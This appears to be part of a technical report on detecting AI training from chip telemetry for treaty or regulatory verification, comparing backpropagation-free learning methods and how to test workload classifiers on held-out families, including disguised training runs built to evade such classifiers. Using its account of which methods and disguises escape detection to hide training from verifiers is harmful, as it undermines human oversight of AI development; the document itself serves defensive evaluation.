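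In August 2026 the same laboratory published a broader test. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems with evolution strategies against models trained with reinforcement learning. On a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning usually did better when a model had one attempt at each problem, the two methods were typically about equal with two attempts, and evolution strategies did better with more. The larger models were compared with reinforcement-learning models released by other groups, so differences in training data or effort may explain part of the gap. For an evaluator, the main point is that forward-only post-training now works at 32 billion parameters, and that people have reasons to use it unrelated to regulation.

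### Training from scratch

There is much less evidence on pretraining, in which a model starts from random weights, and it depends on EGGROLL, a method that makes very large populations practical. When every copy has its own dense noise, the chip must fetch a separate set of weights for each copy, and memory becomes the bottleneck. EGGROLL builds the noise for a matrix *W* from two thin matrices, so each copy computes *Wx* plus a small correction. The chip can then compute *Wx*, the larger part of the work, for all the copies in one efficient batch. Sarkar and colleagues report speeds more than a hundred times those of ordinary evolution strategies at large population sizes, and up to 91% of the throughput of pure batch inference.

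They used it to train a language model from scratch in which every weight is an eight-bit integer. Backpropagation needs special handling for such coarse numbers, but evolution strategies need only a score. With a population of 1,048,576, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a model they trained with backpropagation.

This result shows that pretraining without a backward pass is possible, so a definition of the class to be caught shouldn't exclude it. It doesn't show that evolution strategies beat backpropagation at pretraining, because the integer model is a recurrent network, which reads text one step at a time, and the comparison model is a Transformer that uses 32-bit numbers. Sarkar and colleagues also trained the Transformer with plain gradient descent, although language-model developers usually prefer an optimizer such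 as Adam. The integer model has six layers with a width of 256, far smaller than any model a treaty would restrict.

### Why estimates get noisier as models grow

A random direction in a space with billions of dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient. The slope along it therefore contains very little information, and most of each update is noise. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give the exact size of the error for a single weight matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, assuming that the loss is close to linear over the distance of a perturbation. If *G* is the true gradient and *Ĝ* the estimate from *N* random directions, the average squared error is

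E‖*Ĝ* − *G*‖² = (*κ*/*N*) ‖*G*‖², with *κ* = *mn* + 1 + 2(*m* + *n* + 1)/*r*

where *r* is the width of the thin matrices that make up the noise. With dense noise the last term disappears and *κ* is just the number of parameters plus one. The error therefore grows in proportion to the number of parameters and shrinks in proportion to the number of directions. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, one direction gives a squared error about 16.8 million times the squared length of the gradient itself. Bringing the error down to the length of the gradient would take about 16.8 million directions.

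The formula also explains why EGGROLL's shortcut adds little error. At this size, noise from the thinnest possible matrices raises the squared error by only 0.098% compared with dense noise. Nearly all the error comes from the number of parameters. EGGROLL reduces the computation needed to test each direction, but each direction is no more informative. Kaya and Hashemi's method scores each copy against the average of the other copies, instead of testing every direction both forwards and backwards. In their measurements, this halved the squared error for the same amount of evaluation. In fourteen post-training comparisons with EGGROLL, on models of up to 14 billion parameters and with equal running time, their method did significantly better in eleven and significantly worse in none.

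An older theorem bounds the same penalty in steps. In 2017 Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved that, for convex functions (those shaped like a single valley), methods of this kind usually need at most *d* times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent, where *d* is the number of parameters. For a language model, that factor would be in the billions. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, and a neural network's loss is not convex, so the theorem does not show that zeroth-order training of a large model must take far more steps.

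In practice, fine-tuning takes far less computation than the limit. Tan and colleagues point to work suggesting that the loss of a pretrained model changes appreciably along relatively few directions. If so, the speed of learning need not depend on the total number of parameters, and noise along the other directions does little harm. Qiu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why a population of 30 was enough, but call the result counterintuitive and leave the cause to future work.

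That explanation may not apply to a model that starts from random weights. Sarkar and colleagues found that pretraining needed large populations, and concluded that two-point methods like MeZO, which test one direction per update, are unsuitable for it. This is plausibly because a pretrained model needs only a small adjustment, while a new one has to change in many ways at once. Their finding comes from their own small model, so it is better evidence about current methods than about what is possible.

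### What published runs cost

In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the zeroth-order methods used roughly 42 times as much computation as Adam and reached somewhat lower average accuracy. The basic zeroth-order methods ran for 20,000 steps, with 16 examples per batch and two forward passes per step, which makes 640,000 passes over a single example. StructZO ran for 400 steps with the same batch size, each with one unperturbed pass and 100 perturbed ones, which makes 646,400. Adam went through 1,024 examples five times, the equivalent of 15,360 forward passes if a forward and a backward pass together take as much computation as three forward passes. The ratio is approximate because Yang and colleagues fixed the budgets in advance, and some runs may have stopped improving earlier.

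This supports the weaker form of the energy argument, but the compute needed is still manageable for small jobs. Yang and colleagues estimate that StructZO would take 3 to 15 hours on a single GPU to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on three of their tasks.

An evaluator cannot assume that zeroth-order training will always use extra energy. In the Countdown experiments, evolution strategies usually reached the accuracy of reinforcement learning with less than 20% as many puzzle evaluations. Reinforcement learning also needs a backward pass over the answers it generates, so evolution strategies probably used less computation in those runs, although Qiu and colleagues counted evaluations rather than operations. *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Dbouk, Gazagnadou and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between the number of steps and the resources each step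 uses, which depends on the hardware and the task.

The penalty looks far worse in pretraining. Sarkar and colleagues update their integer model after each copy has read 100 tokens, so one update at the largest population takes about 105 million token evaluations. A backpropagation update on 16 sequences of 100 tokens would take the equivalent of about 4,800. The total also depends on how many updates each method needs, but those numbers would have to differ enormously to close this gap.

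### How close a step comes to inference

Li and Ding measured how much longer a zeroth-order step takes than the forward passes it contains. Their system, Infer-ZO, runs the steps in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. On Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, a full step took 92.99 milliseconds, and the same forward passes without the perturbations or the update took 91.93, a difference of 1.16%. In a separate sweep of 15 models, the difference ranged from 1.63% to 10.23%, and it was at most 5.03% for models with at least 6.7 billion parameters.

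The system trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model for 20,000 steps to judge whether film reviews are positive, and the model reached 91.40% accuracy. The released code for LOZO reached 91.07%. At 93 milliseconds per step, 20,000 steps on the 14-billion-parameter model would take about 31 minutes.

The 1.16% is a difference in time, and Li and Ding did not record power. EGGROLL's 91% is likewise a ratio of speeds. Li and Ding's matched inference workload scored short texts in batches of 16, with no generation. A server that answers users spends much of its time on decode, so its power draw could look quite different from that of either the scoring workload or the zeroth-order step. The measurement suggests that a classifier would struggle to tell a zeroth-order step from bulk scoring of the same texts, but it gives no reason to think that the step would resemble a chat service.

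### Which features would remain

The five features in the previous section's audit table behave differently without a backward pass. No one has published power traces of these runs, so the predictions below come from the algorithms and from measured times and memory. An evaluator should check each one by recording actual runs.

Energy per token should fall to that of the inference the method uses. A two-sided step on a loss uses roughly the energy per token of reading a prompt, while evolution strategies on generated answers also use the higher energy per token of decode.

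These methods should use almost none of the memory that backpropagation needs for activations. On Llama 3 8B, GRZO peaked at 17.82 gigabytes, only 0.5% more than forward passes alone. The activation-guided methods inspect each layer's inputs but keep only a small summary. Some runs may also not store the optimizer's running averages. Dbouk and colleagues found that a zeroth-order version of Adam, which stores these averages for every parameter, learned no faster than a well-tuned method without them, because the gradient estimates are too uniformly noisy for the averages to help. Some runs will store them anyway, so memory use could vary between implementations of the same algorithm.

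The power dip at the update is the feature most likely to remain, but it depends heavily on the implementation. With conventional dense weight writes on Qwen3-14B, Li and Ding measured 1,093 gigabytes of parameter data moving per step and a step time of 911 milliseconds. Their own version, Infer-ZO, moved 1.35 gigabytes and took 98 milliseconds, although about 107 milliseconds of the saving came from skipping computation on padding. In the conventional version, the chip probably spends more than half of each step moving weights rather than doing arithmetic. That could produce a deeper and more frequent dip than backpropagation does, and Gargiulo and Kulp's dip detector might well detect it. Infer-ZO's much smaller transfers might produce no visible dip.

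Evolution strategies fall somewhere in between. Qiu and colleagues perturb the weights layer by layer before scoring each copy of the model and restore them afterwards, so the chip rewrites the model twice per copy. These writes would be rare, because the chip spends much longer generating answers to a set of questions between them. At the end of the iteration, the main process regenerates the noise for all 30 copies and adds it to the weights one copy at a time. On the chip running that process, the update could appear as a long stretch of memory-bound work unlike anything in ordinary inference.

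Zeroth-order fine-tuning and evolution strategies should produce no gradient traffic between chips. A single GPU running a two-sided method exchanges nothing, and workers evaluating a population exchange scores instead of gradients. Implementations that send the new weights to every chip would still produce a burst of traffic once per iteration. A model too large for one chip would also produce traffic, because its parts must exchange intermediate results during every forward pass, as they do in inference.

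These workloads should often still be periodic, since the periodicity comes from the schedule. Yang and colleagues timed MeZO steps on Llama 3.1 8B at between 0.66 and 2.7 seconds, depending on the task. This is close to the one-second cycle in Kimpson and colleagues' model of training, though it would come from a single card rather than a synchronized cluster. StructZO's steps took 27 to 133 seconds, each containing about a hundred similar forward passes. Evolution strategies also have a repeating cycle, because every worker has to wait for the slowest before the update, but the length of each iteration depends on how long the answers are. A classifier that flagged these runs by their periodicity would probably also flag the permitted bulk jobs that Kimpson and colleagues expect to have a training-like cycle.

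Arithmetic density has the same problem, because prompt reading at full precision is as arithmetically dense as training. A classifier that relied on density would probably flag a two-sided run, but for a reason unrelated to learning. A detection rate for zeroth-order runs is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the false-alarm rate on matched inference.

### What to record

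The table lists published kinds of run that an evaluator could reproduce, each with the permitted workload that makes the fairest comparison. The sizes are the largest the papers report for each kind.

| Kind of run | Largest model | Published budget | Matched permitted workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided steps with full weight writes (MeZO) | 30 billion parameters | 20,000 steps of 16 examples | Scoring the same texts in batches |
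| Two-sided steps in serving software (Infer-ZO) | 32 billion parameters, for timing | 20,000 steps, on a model of 1.3 billion | Scoring the same texts with the same software |
| Many directions per step (StructZO) | 30 billion parameters | 400 steps of 100 directions | Scoring the same texts in batches |
| Evolution strategies with dense noise | 32 billion parameters | Population of 30, on models up to 8 billion | Generating answers to the same questions |
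| Evolution strategies with low-rank noise (EGGROLL) | 14 billion parameters | Up to 1,024 answers at once per GPU, on a model of 1.5 billion | Generating answers with many adapters loaded |
| Pretraining with evolution strategies | Six layers, 256 wide | Population of up to 1,048,576 | Scoring text with the same small model |

The evaluator should keep the population size, number of steps and loss curve with each recording, because a run that failed to learn might have used settings that nobody would choose. The matched workload should use the same model, chip, batch size and text. Otherwise the classifier could tell the two recordings apart by an incidental difference, and the evaluator would mistake this for detecting learning.

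Recordings also have to be longer than Gargiulo and Kulp's five-second captures, which would usually fall between two StructZO updates. With evolution strategies on long answers, a whole iteration could last many minutes. The evaluator should therefore record several full iterations and report both the score for the whole run and how many windows contained a weight update.

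## Forward-only and local learning rules as test workloads

Another line of research removes backpropagation but, unlike zeroth-order methods, still computes a derivative for each layer. Researchers pursue it mostly to save memory or because the brain seems to have nothing like a backward pass. None of the 62 runs that Kimpson recorded use these methods either, and the only ordinary training among them is full fine-tuning and LoRA.

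Papers tend to call all these methods "backpropagation-free", but they differ in whether they run a backward pass, which matters to a verifier. Forward-only rules, such as Forward-Forward, have no backward pass because each layer updates its weights using only what it computed on the way forward. Local learning rules, such as Mono-Forward and SOLO, still run backward passes, but each stays inside one block. Direct feedback alignment doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it sends the final error to every layer without passing it through the layers in between.

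### How Forward-Forward updates a layer

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced Forward-Forward in 2022. It replaces the forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one over real ("positive") data and one over corrupted ("negative") data. For an image classifier, the positive example can be a picture marked with its correct label, and the negative example the same picture marked with a wrong one. Each layer learns to respond strongly to positive data and weakly to negative data. The strength of the response is the goodness *G*, the sum of the layer's squared activations, and each layer has its own loss:

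loss = −log *σ*(*G*⁺ − *b*) − log *σ*(*b* − *G*⁻)

Here *G*⁺ and *G*⁻ are the goodness on positive and negative data, *b* is a threshold, and *σ* squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The value *p* = *σ*(*G* − *b*) is the layer's estimate of the probability that an example is positive. If the layer computes *h* = *Wx* and sets negative entries to zero, the slope of the goodness with respect to *W* is 2*hx*ᵀ, so the update is a short formula:

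positive example: new *W* = *W* + *η*(1 − *p*) 2*hx*ᵀ

negative example: new *W* = *W* − *ηp* 2*hx*ᵀ

Take a layer with a single unit, weights (0.5, 0.5), input (1, 2), a threshold of 2 and a step size of 0.1. The activation is 1.5 and the goodness is 2.25, so *p* is 0.56. If the example is positive, the weights become (0.63, 0.76) and the goodness on the same input rises to 4.65. If it is negative, the weights become (0.33, 0.16) and the goodness falls to 0.43. The layer then rescales its output to a standard length, which removes the goodness from what the next layer receives. The next layer updates its own weights in the same way.

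Forward-Forward sends no error signal backwards, but it still does more arithmetic than inference. It omits backpropagation's *W*ᵀ*g*, but its *hx*ᵀ is as large as the *gx*ᵀ it replaces. Each example therefore takes about two matrix products per layer instead of three, and a positive and negative pair takes four. If energy use were proportional to arithmetic, Forward-Forward's energy per token would fall between those of prefill and backpropagation.

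### How far Forward-Forward scales

Hinton's version reached about 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, roughly 35 points below convolutional networks trained with backpropagation. Later variants did much better. In *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, Chen (2026) built one that reached 91.8% and used it to test whether the remaining gap closes on harder tasks.

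Chen first trained networks to reproduce the labels that a small fixed network gave to 20,000 synthetic examples. The control was a backpropagation network with the same layers and the same loss at each layer, but gradients could also flow between its layers. The Forward-Forward variant trailed this control by 0.23 percentage points with five classes and led it by 2.00 with 50. On real photographs, the variant trailed by 2.40 points on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and by 5.93 on CIFAR-100, which has 100. Chen's explanation is that adding classes to the synthetic task only adds outputs, while adding classes of real photographs also makes them harder to tell apart.

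Larger images widen the gap further. On 100 classes of full-size ImageNet photographs, Chen's variant reached 49.4% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for a backpropagation network of a different design. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a review of learning rules, reports a best Forward-Forward result of 26.21% on the full 1,000 classes, where a standard backpropagation network reaches 76.21%. An evaluator who validated a Forward-Forward workload only on synthetic data could easily mistake it for a serious substitute for backpropagation and give it too much weight in the test set.

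Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, offer two reasons for the gap. One is that all the layers update at once, so each layer learns from inputs that the layers below keep changing. They write *V*ₖ for the average distance, after *k* steps, between each layer's loss and the best loss it could reach, and prove a bound of the form

*V*ₖ ≤ (1 − *ημ*/2)ᵏ *V*₀ + plateau

where *μ* measures how steeply the loss falls. The first term shrinks towards zero, but the plateau doesn't depend on *k*, so more training need not remove it. The other reason is that deeper layers come to represent all inputs as nearly the same. Once that happens, a deeper layer has little left to learn from, however long it trains. Under backpropagation, the error signals that reach each layer stay varied.

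The convergence proof covers only weights close to their starting values, an assumption that suits very wide networks, and an upper bound can't show that the plateau must exist. Wu and colleagues do report a training run that improved quickly and then levelled off, as the theory suggests. That run and the ImageNet figures make a large language model trained with Forward-Forward unlikely for now. *SOLO*, a 2026 paper on local learning, also notes that forward-only rules have not reached language-model pretraining. Forward-only rules still belong in a test set because small runs are easy to record and update weights without a backward pass, but failing to detect them would matter less than failing to detect zeroth-order fine-tuning.

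### Backward passes that stop early

Mono-Forward, which Gong and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives each layer its own classifier. To train layer *i*, the program computes the layer's activations from the output of the layer below, which it treats as fixed data, and multiplies them by a learned matrix *M*ᵢ to get a score for each class. It compares the scores with the correct label, computes gradients only for *M*ᵢ and the layer's weights *W*ᵢ, and updates both before moving to the next batch. Once layer *i* is trained, the program freezes it and starts on the layer above.

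Each Mono-Forward update contains a backward pass, although researchers often group the method with the forward-only algorithms. The pass runs from the loss through *M*ᵢ into *W*ᵢ and stops there, so the program never needs to compute *W*ᵢᵀ*g*. It still has to run every batch through the frozen layers below. Near the end of training a deep network, most of the arithmetic would therefore be forward passes, and a window from that stage might resemble inference much more than a window from the start would.

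Direct feedback alignment goes back to work by Arild Nøkland in 2016. A complete forward pass gives the error at the output, *δ*. Each layer then multiplies *δ* by its own random matrix *B*, which never changes, and uses the result in place of the error signal that backpropagation would have delivered:

*g* = *Bδ* ⊙ *σ*′(*a*)

Here *a* is the layer's output before its activation function, *σ*′ is the slope of that function, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. *σ* here is the activation function, not the squashing function used above. The weight gradient is *gx*ᵀ, as in backpropagation. All layers can update at the same time, but each has to keep its input until *δ* arrives, so training should still need memory for activations.

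Direct feedback alignment works tolerably in shallow networks but badly in deep ones. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-100 with a separate feedback signal for each of 16 modules. Direct feedback alignment reached 15.2% accuracy, against 68.0% for backpropagation. Their version, which replaces the random matrix with a small learned network, reached 50.5%. The small network learns from its own loss, so the method reintroduces short backward passes.

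### SOLO and local learning at two billion parameters

Evaluators can no longer dismiss local learning as a technique for image classification. Earlier work on language models used only small Transformers, or models of up to 774 million parameters trained repeatedly on one small collection of text. In September 2026, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, pretrained models of 340 million to 2 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. They describe their method as the first local learning method to pretrain a billion-parameter language model from scratch.

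They split a 24-layer Transformer into two or four modules. Each module goes through the following steps:

1. It takes the output of the module below as fixed data and runs a forward pass through its own layers.
2. A small extra network, the auxiliary head, turns the result into a prediction of the next token. The last step of this prediction uses a copy of the model's final output matrix, taken from the previous training step.
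3. The program computes a loss and runs a backward pass through the head and the module's own layers, where it stops.
4. The module updates its weights, discards its activations and passes its output upwards.

Only the last module's loss updates the shared output matrix. Earlier local methods gave each head its own matrix, but Yin and colleagues found that sharing one worked better. At 1.3 billion parameters with two modules, sharing raised average accuracy by 1.6 points. They attribute this to all the modules learning to represent tokens in the same terms, and to the copied matrix carrying information from the final module without a gradient.

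With two modules, SOLO averaged 41.5% accuracy on six tests without task-specific training at 340 million parameters, the same as backpropagation. At 2 billion, it averaged 45.8% against backpropagation's 46.1%. With four modules, SOLO trailed by at most 0.9 points. These averages somewhat understate SOLO's disadvantage, because two of the six tests hardly distinguish either model from guessing. Both methods scored close to 50% on WinoGrande, where each question has two options, and close to 25% on the harder half of ARC, where most have four. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is more sensitive. With two modules, SOLO's perplexity was 3.6% higher than backpropagation's at 340 million parameters and 3.1% higher at 2 billion. With four modules, the gap shrank from 11.2% at the smaller size to 6.1% at the larger.

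The gap narrowed as models grew, whereas Forward-Forward's gap widened on harder image tasks. But the largest run took only about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly one fifty-thousandth of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Yin and colleagues also left out post-training and mixture-of-experts layers, which many large models use.

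SOLO is mainly attractive for hardware with limited memory or slow connections. *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (2026) puts the activations that backpropagation has to hold at about 69 gigabytes for a 32-layer model of width 4,096 reading eight sequences of 4,096 tokens. A SOLO module needs to hold only its own activations. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, peak memory per GPU fell from 48.9 gigabytes to 32.7 with two modules and 20.9 with four.

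SOLO also removes a source of idle time in a pipeline, where each GPU holds a few consecutive layers. With *p* GPUs and *M* small batches per step, a standard backpropagation pipeline leaves each GPU idle for a fraction (*p* − 1)/(*M* + *p* − 1) of the step, or about 23% with 8 GPUs and 24 batches. SOLO reached up to 1.44 times the throughput of that pipeline. When Yin and colleagues slowed the link between two GPUs to one gigabit per second, backpropagation lost 51% of its throughput and SOLO lost 1.2%. On the 24-layer models, however, with the batch size held fixed, SOLO ran at 0.72 to 0.91 times the speed of the standard pipeline. Still, a developer with scattered or modest hardware could choose SOLO for ordinary engineering reasons, so it should take priority over Forward-Forward in the test set.

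### Whether SOLO contradicts the August review

Al Mubasher and Awad concluded in an August 2026 review that no strictly local rule had matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet task or on a GPT-class language model with comparable training compute. A month later, SOLO came within one point of backpropagation on a language model. The two claims are compatible because "local" has a different meaning in each.

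In their review, Al Mubasher and Awad call a rule strictly local only if it sends no error signal through the network. Their examples are rules that change each connection according to the activity at its two ends, as some connections in the brain appear to do. A SOLO module sends an error signal back through the head and 6 or 12 layers. It is local only in that no gradient crosses between modules, which is a much weaker condition. By the review's standard, SOLO is closer to backpropagation than to the rules the review found inadequate.

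Even without this difference, there would be room for doubt, because the review requires parity and SOLO's perplexity was still about 3% worse. The review also does not specify how large a GPT-class model must be, so a strict reader could exclude a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 15 billion tokens, although GPT-2 was smaller.

The energy argument for recognising training depends on the two backward products. SOLO computes both in nearly every layer, and with two modules its auxiliary heads add 11–13% to the arithmetic per token. A detector that responds to the energy of the backward pass should therefore work about as well on SOLO as on ordinary training, but not as well on a zeroth-order run. SOLO mainly changes memory use and the order of events. On a single GPU, a four-module step contains four short forward passes, four short backward passes and four small optimizer updates instead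 of one of each. The classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp built relied heavily on the update, so splitting it is worth recording.

### What the hardware measurements show

Most claims that these methods save energy come from counting operations. In *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation*, Spyra and Dzwinel (2025) measured energy use instead. They ran almost 1,000 training jobs on A100 GPUs and read power, memory and utilisation from each chip's telemetry five times a second.

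Forward-Forward used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy as backpropagation, and 0.91 to 1.06 times as much memory. By the count of matrix products above, a pair of examples should take only about a third more computation than one backpropagation example, so most of the extra energy probably comes from needing more passes over the data. The memory figure is more surprising, since Forward-Forward does not need to store activations. Chen found something similar on a GPU with 8 GB of memory, where the Forward-Forward variant peaked at 7.90 GB and backpropagation with gradient accumulation at 4.18 GB. A verifier shouldn't assume that a method will use less memory in practice because it can work without stored activations.

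Mono-Forward did better. Given the same number of passes over the data as backpropagation, it used 12.5% and 19.9% less energy on the two largest networks and about a quarter less memory. When trained until it stopped improving, it needed 3.5 to 4.5 times as many passes as backpropagation and 3.2 to 4.0 times as much energy, but it ended up more accurate, by 3.90 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.04 on CIFAR-100.

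That seems to contradict Chen, who found that cutting the gradients between layers reduced accuracy on the same two sets of photographs, but the networks were very different. Spyra and Dzwinel used simple networks that don't use the layout of the picture. These reached at most 66% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while their convolutional network reached 85.6% with backpropagation. Cutting the gradient may help a network that would otherwise overfit and hurt one that is well suited to the task, but neither study tested this.

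These measurements are poorly suited to testing classifiers because the networks had 14 million weights or fewer and left the chip mostly idle. Average utilisation was 11.5% for backpropagation and 6.0% for Mono-Forward, and average power stayed between 59 and 77 watts on a chip rated for 400. A classifier could label all of these runs as idle, and that result would not show how it handles the learning rule. Spyra and Dzwinel have kept 1,027 power traces and offer them on request. The traces would be useful for first checking whether a classifier's software can handle such runs, but a fair test needs networks large enough to keep the chip busy.

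### The method families side by side

The table covers the five features from the audit for each family of methods. "Measured" means someone has published a measurement of that feature, sometimes only on small networks. "Inferred" means the entry follows from the algorithm or from a related measurement, such as step time. "Unknown" means neither is enough to determine the entry clearly.

The gradient traffic column depends on how training is split across chips. Forward-only and local rules send no gradient between layers, so they reduce traffic when the layers are spread across chips in a pipeline. Yin and colleagues measured half as much pipeline traffic for SOLO. But when every chip holds a full copy of the model, as in most of their pretraining runs, the chips must still combine their updates, whichever learning rule they use.

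| Family | Energy per token | Memory for activations | Power dip at the update | Gradient traffic | Periodicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | About three times a forward pass (inferred from arithmetic) | Large (measured) | Visible (measured) | Heavy (measured) | Strong in synchronised clusters (measured) |
| Zeroth-order methods | Close to that of scoring the same text (inferred from step time) | Almost none (measured) | Large or absent, depending on the code (inferred from data movement) | None (inferred) | Regular steps on a single chip (inferred from step time) |
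| Evolution strategies | Close to that of generating the same answers (inferred) | None (inferred) | Rare but possibly long (inferred) | Scores, and sometimes new weights (inferred) | One cycle per iteration, of varying length (inferred) |
| Forward-only rules (Forward-Forward) | About twice a forward pass (inferred from arithmetic) | Similar to backpropagation in small networks (measured) | Unknown | None between layers, but some between copies of a model (inferred) | Unknown |
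| Local learning (Mono-Forward, SOLO) | Somewhat below backpropagation in small networks (measured), slightly above it for SOLO (inferred from arithmetic) | Lower than backpropagation (measured) | Several smaller dips in place of one (inferred) | Half as much in a pipeline (measured), unchanged between copies of a model (inferred) | Repeating steps with less waiting between chips (inferred) |

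## Testing on whole families of methods left out of the reference set

To estimate how well a classifier handles an unfamiliar training method, an evaluator has to keep some recordings out of the fit and use them only for scoring. If the evaluator instead added recordings of every method described so far to the reference set and refitted the classifier, it could score highly, but only on methods it was fitted to. The result of a held-out test depends heavily on which recordings the evaluator keeps out.

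### Six things to hold out

Rahman and Tajdari cut 1,396 runs into 26,496 windows of 30 seconds, starting a new window every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their readings. If they had split the windows at random, nearly every test window would have had an overlapping neighbour in the training data, and the classifier could have scored well by recognising individual runs. They therefore kept all the windows from a run on the same side of the split.

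Holding out runs is the least an evaluator should do. Stricter tests remove everything of one kind, and each estimates something different.

| Held out | What the reference set still contains | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Other runs of the same workloads | Performance on repeats of familiar jobs |
| Models | The same training methods on other models | Performance on a new model trained in a familiar way |
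| Chips | The same workloads on other chips | Performance on new hardware |
| Disguises | Undisguised training and other disguises | Performance on a new way of hiding familiar training |
| Learning algorithms | Training by other algorithms | Performance on a system that learns in a new way |
| Everything after a date | Everything from before that date | How far performance falls after deployment |

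A good score in one row is weak evidence about the others. For example, a classifier tested on an unfamiliar chip may have seen all the test workloads on other chips, in which case its score measures only how well it handles new hardware.

### Splitting by date

Malware research shows how much splitting data by date can change a result. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) re-tested classifiers that detect malicious Android apps, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They scored each classifier by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier flags most of the malware and most of its flags are correct.

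Researchers usually tested malware classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation, in which they divide the apps at random into ten parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the other nine. Two well-known classifiers scored 0.91 and 0.83 this way. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of close relatives, and a random split is likely to put at least one member of every family in the training data. After deployment, a classifier has to handle families that did not exist when it was trained.

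The permitted and prohibited examples used to test a workload classifier should also come from the same period. In the same experiments, the two scores rose to 0.77 and 0.65 when the harmless apps and the malware came from different years, probably because the classifiers could tell old apps from new ones by the Android functions they used. Similarly, an evaluator who recorded training in 2024 and inference in 2026 might end up with a classifier that detects software versions.

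The test set should also contain a realistic share of prohibited work. One of the malware classifiers, unchanged, scored 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.96 when 90% were. In Rahman and Tajdari's reference set, 62% of the runs are training, and 97.4% of the classifier's flags were correct. If only 1% of the monitored work were training, as in the earlier example of 1,000 jobs, about 25% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates.

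The split can change which classifier looks best. Of the three that Pendlebury and colleagues compared, the one that fell to 0.32 had the highest published score, but a deep-learning classifier did best over the two test years, with an average of 0.64.

To apply this to training methods, an evaluator could fit a classifier only to methods published by the end of 2024 and test it on later ones. MeZO would then be in the reference set, and GRZO, AGZO, Infer-ZO and SOLO would be in the test. Many later zeroth-order methods reuse MeZO's code, so part of the test would resemble the reference set. That overlap is realistic, but the test would overestimate how well the classifier handles a method with no relatives in the reference set. Measuring that case requires leaving out the whole zeroth-order family, including MeZO.

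Regular refitting should slow the decline but may not stop it. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the malware study, found that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even with retraining.

### Rahman and Tajdari's twenty families

Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. The set has 867 training runs, 352 inference runs, mostly of language models, and 185 other runs, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idling.

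They compute 166 features from each window. Of these, 117 are summary statistics (13 for each of the nine telemetry signals), and the rest describe repetition, memory growth and the relations between signals. A random forest of 400 trees reached 98.2% accuracy on held-out runs. A linear model with the same features reached 89.8%, so the forest must be using combinations of features, which makes it hard to predict how it will classify an unfamiliar workload.

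The classifiers handled new workloads and new chips well as long as nobody disguised the training. Accuracy averaged 97.6% on undisguised workloads left out of the reference set one at a time, and was at least 99.4% on each GPU model left out the same way. The variety of chips in the reference set mattered, though. Classifiers fitted to a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre cards.

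Disguised workloads were harder to classify. Rahman and Tajdari built up 20 families of disguise over five rounds, each time designing new disguises against the current classifier and then refitting it with recordings of them. For each family, they fitted a classifier to the undisguised workloads and the other 19 families, then tested it on the family they had left out.

| Round | Kind of disguise | Caught by the previous round's classifier | Caught after refitting, with the family left out |
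|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of earlier disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Disguised distributed training | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Designed with full knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

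On average, the refitted classifiers caught 92.2% of the runs in a family they had not seen. Without the two families from the last round, the average was 95.2%. Five of the 20 families had rates below 90%: 87.4%, 87.3%, 80.4%, 59.1% and 42.6%. The lowest rate was for a disguised form of LoRA from round 5. The study's overall accuracy of 98.2% was measured on held-out runs from the whole reference set, but Gargiulo and Kulp, citing the study three months later, gave it as the mean on held-out families.

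The last two columns of the table simulate different situations. The previous round's classifier was fitted without any disguises from the new round, so its rates resemble those from a split by date. A verifier who had deployed the round 2 classifier would have caught only about half of the training disguised in round 3. The refitted classifiers were also fitted on other disguises from the same round, often close relatives of the family left out. Rahman and Tajdari write in their description of the protocol that the fit included every other family, but in the notes to their detailed results that it included only families from the same or earlier rounds.

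The refitted classifiers also benefit from features that Rahman and Tajdari added in response to the disguises of rounds 3 and 5. When they left out a family from round 5, the classifier was not trained on that family's recordings, but the two had already chosen features with those recordings in mind. A real verifier would also add features, but only after first meeting a new disguise. To measure performance on that first encounter, an evaluator has to fix the features, window length and threshold before anyone looks at the left-out recordings.

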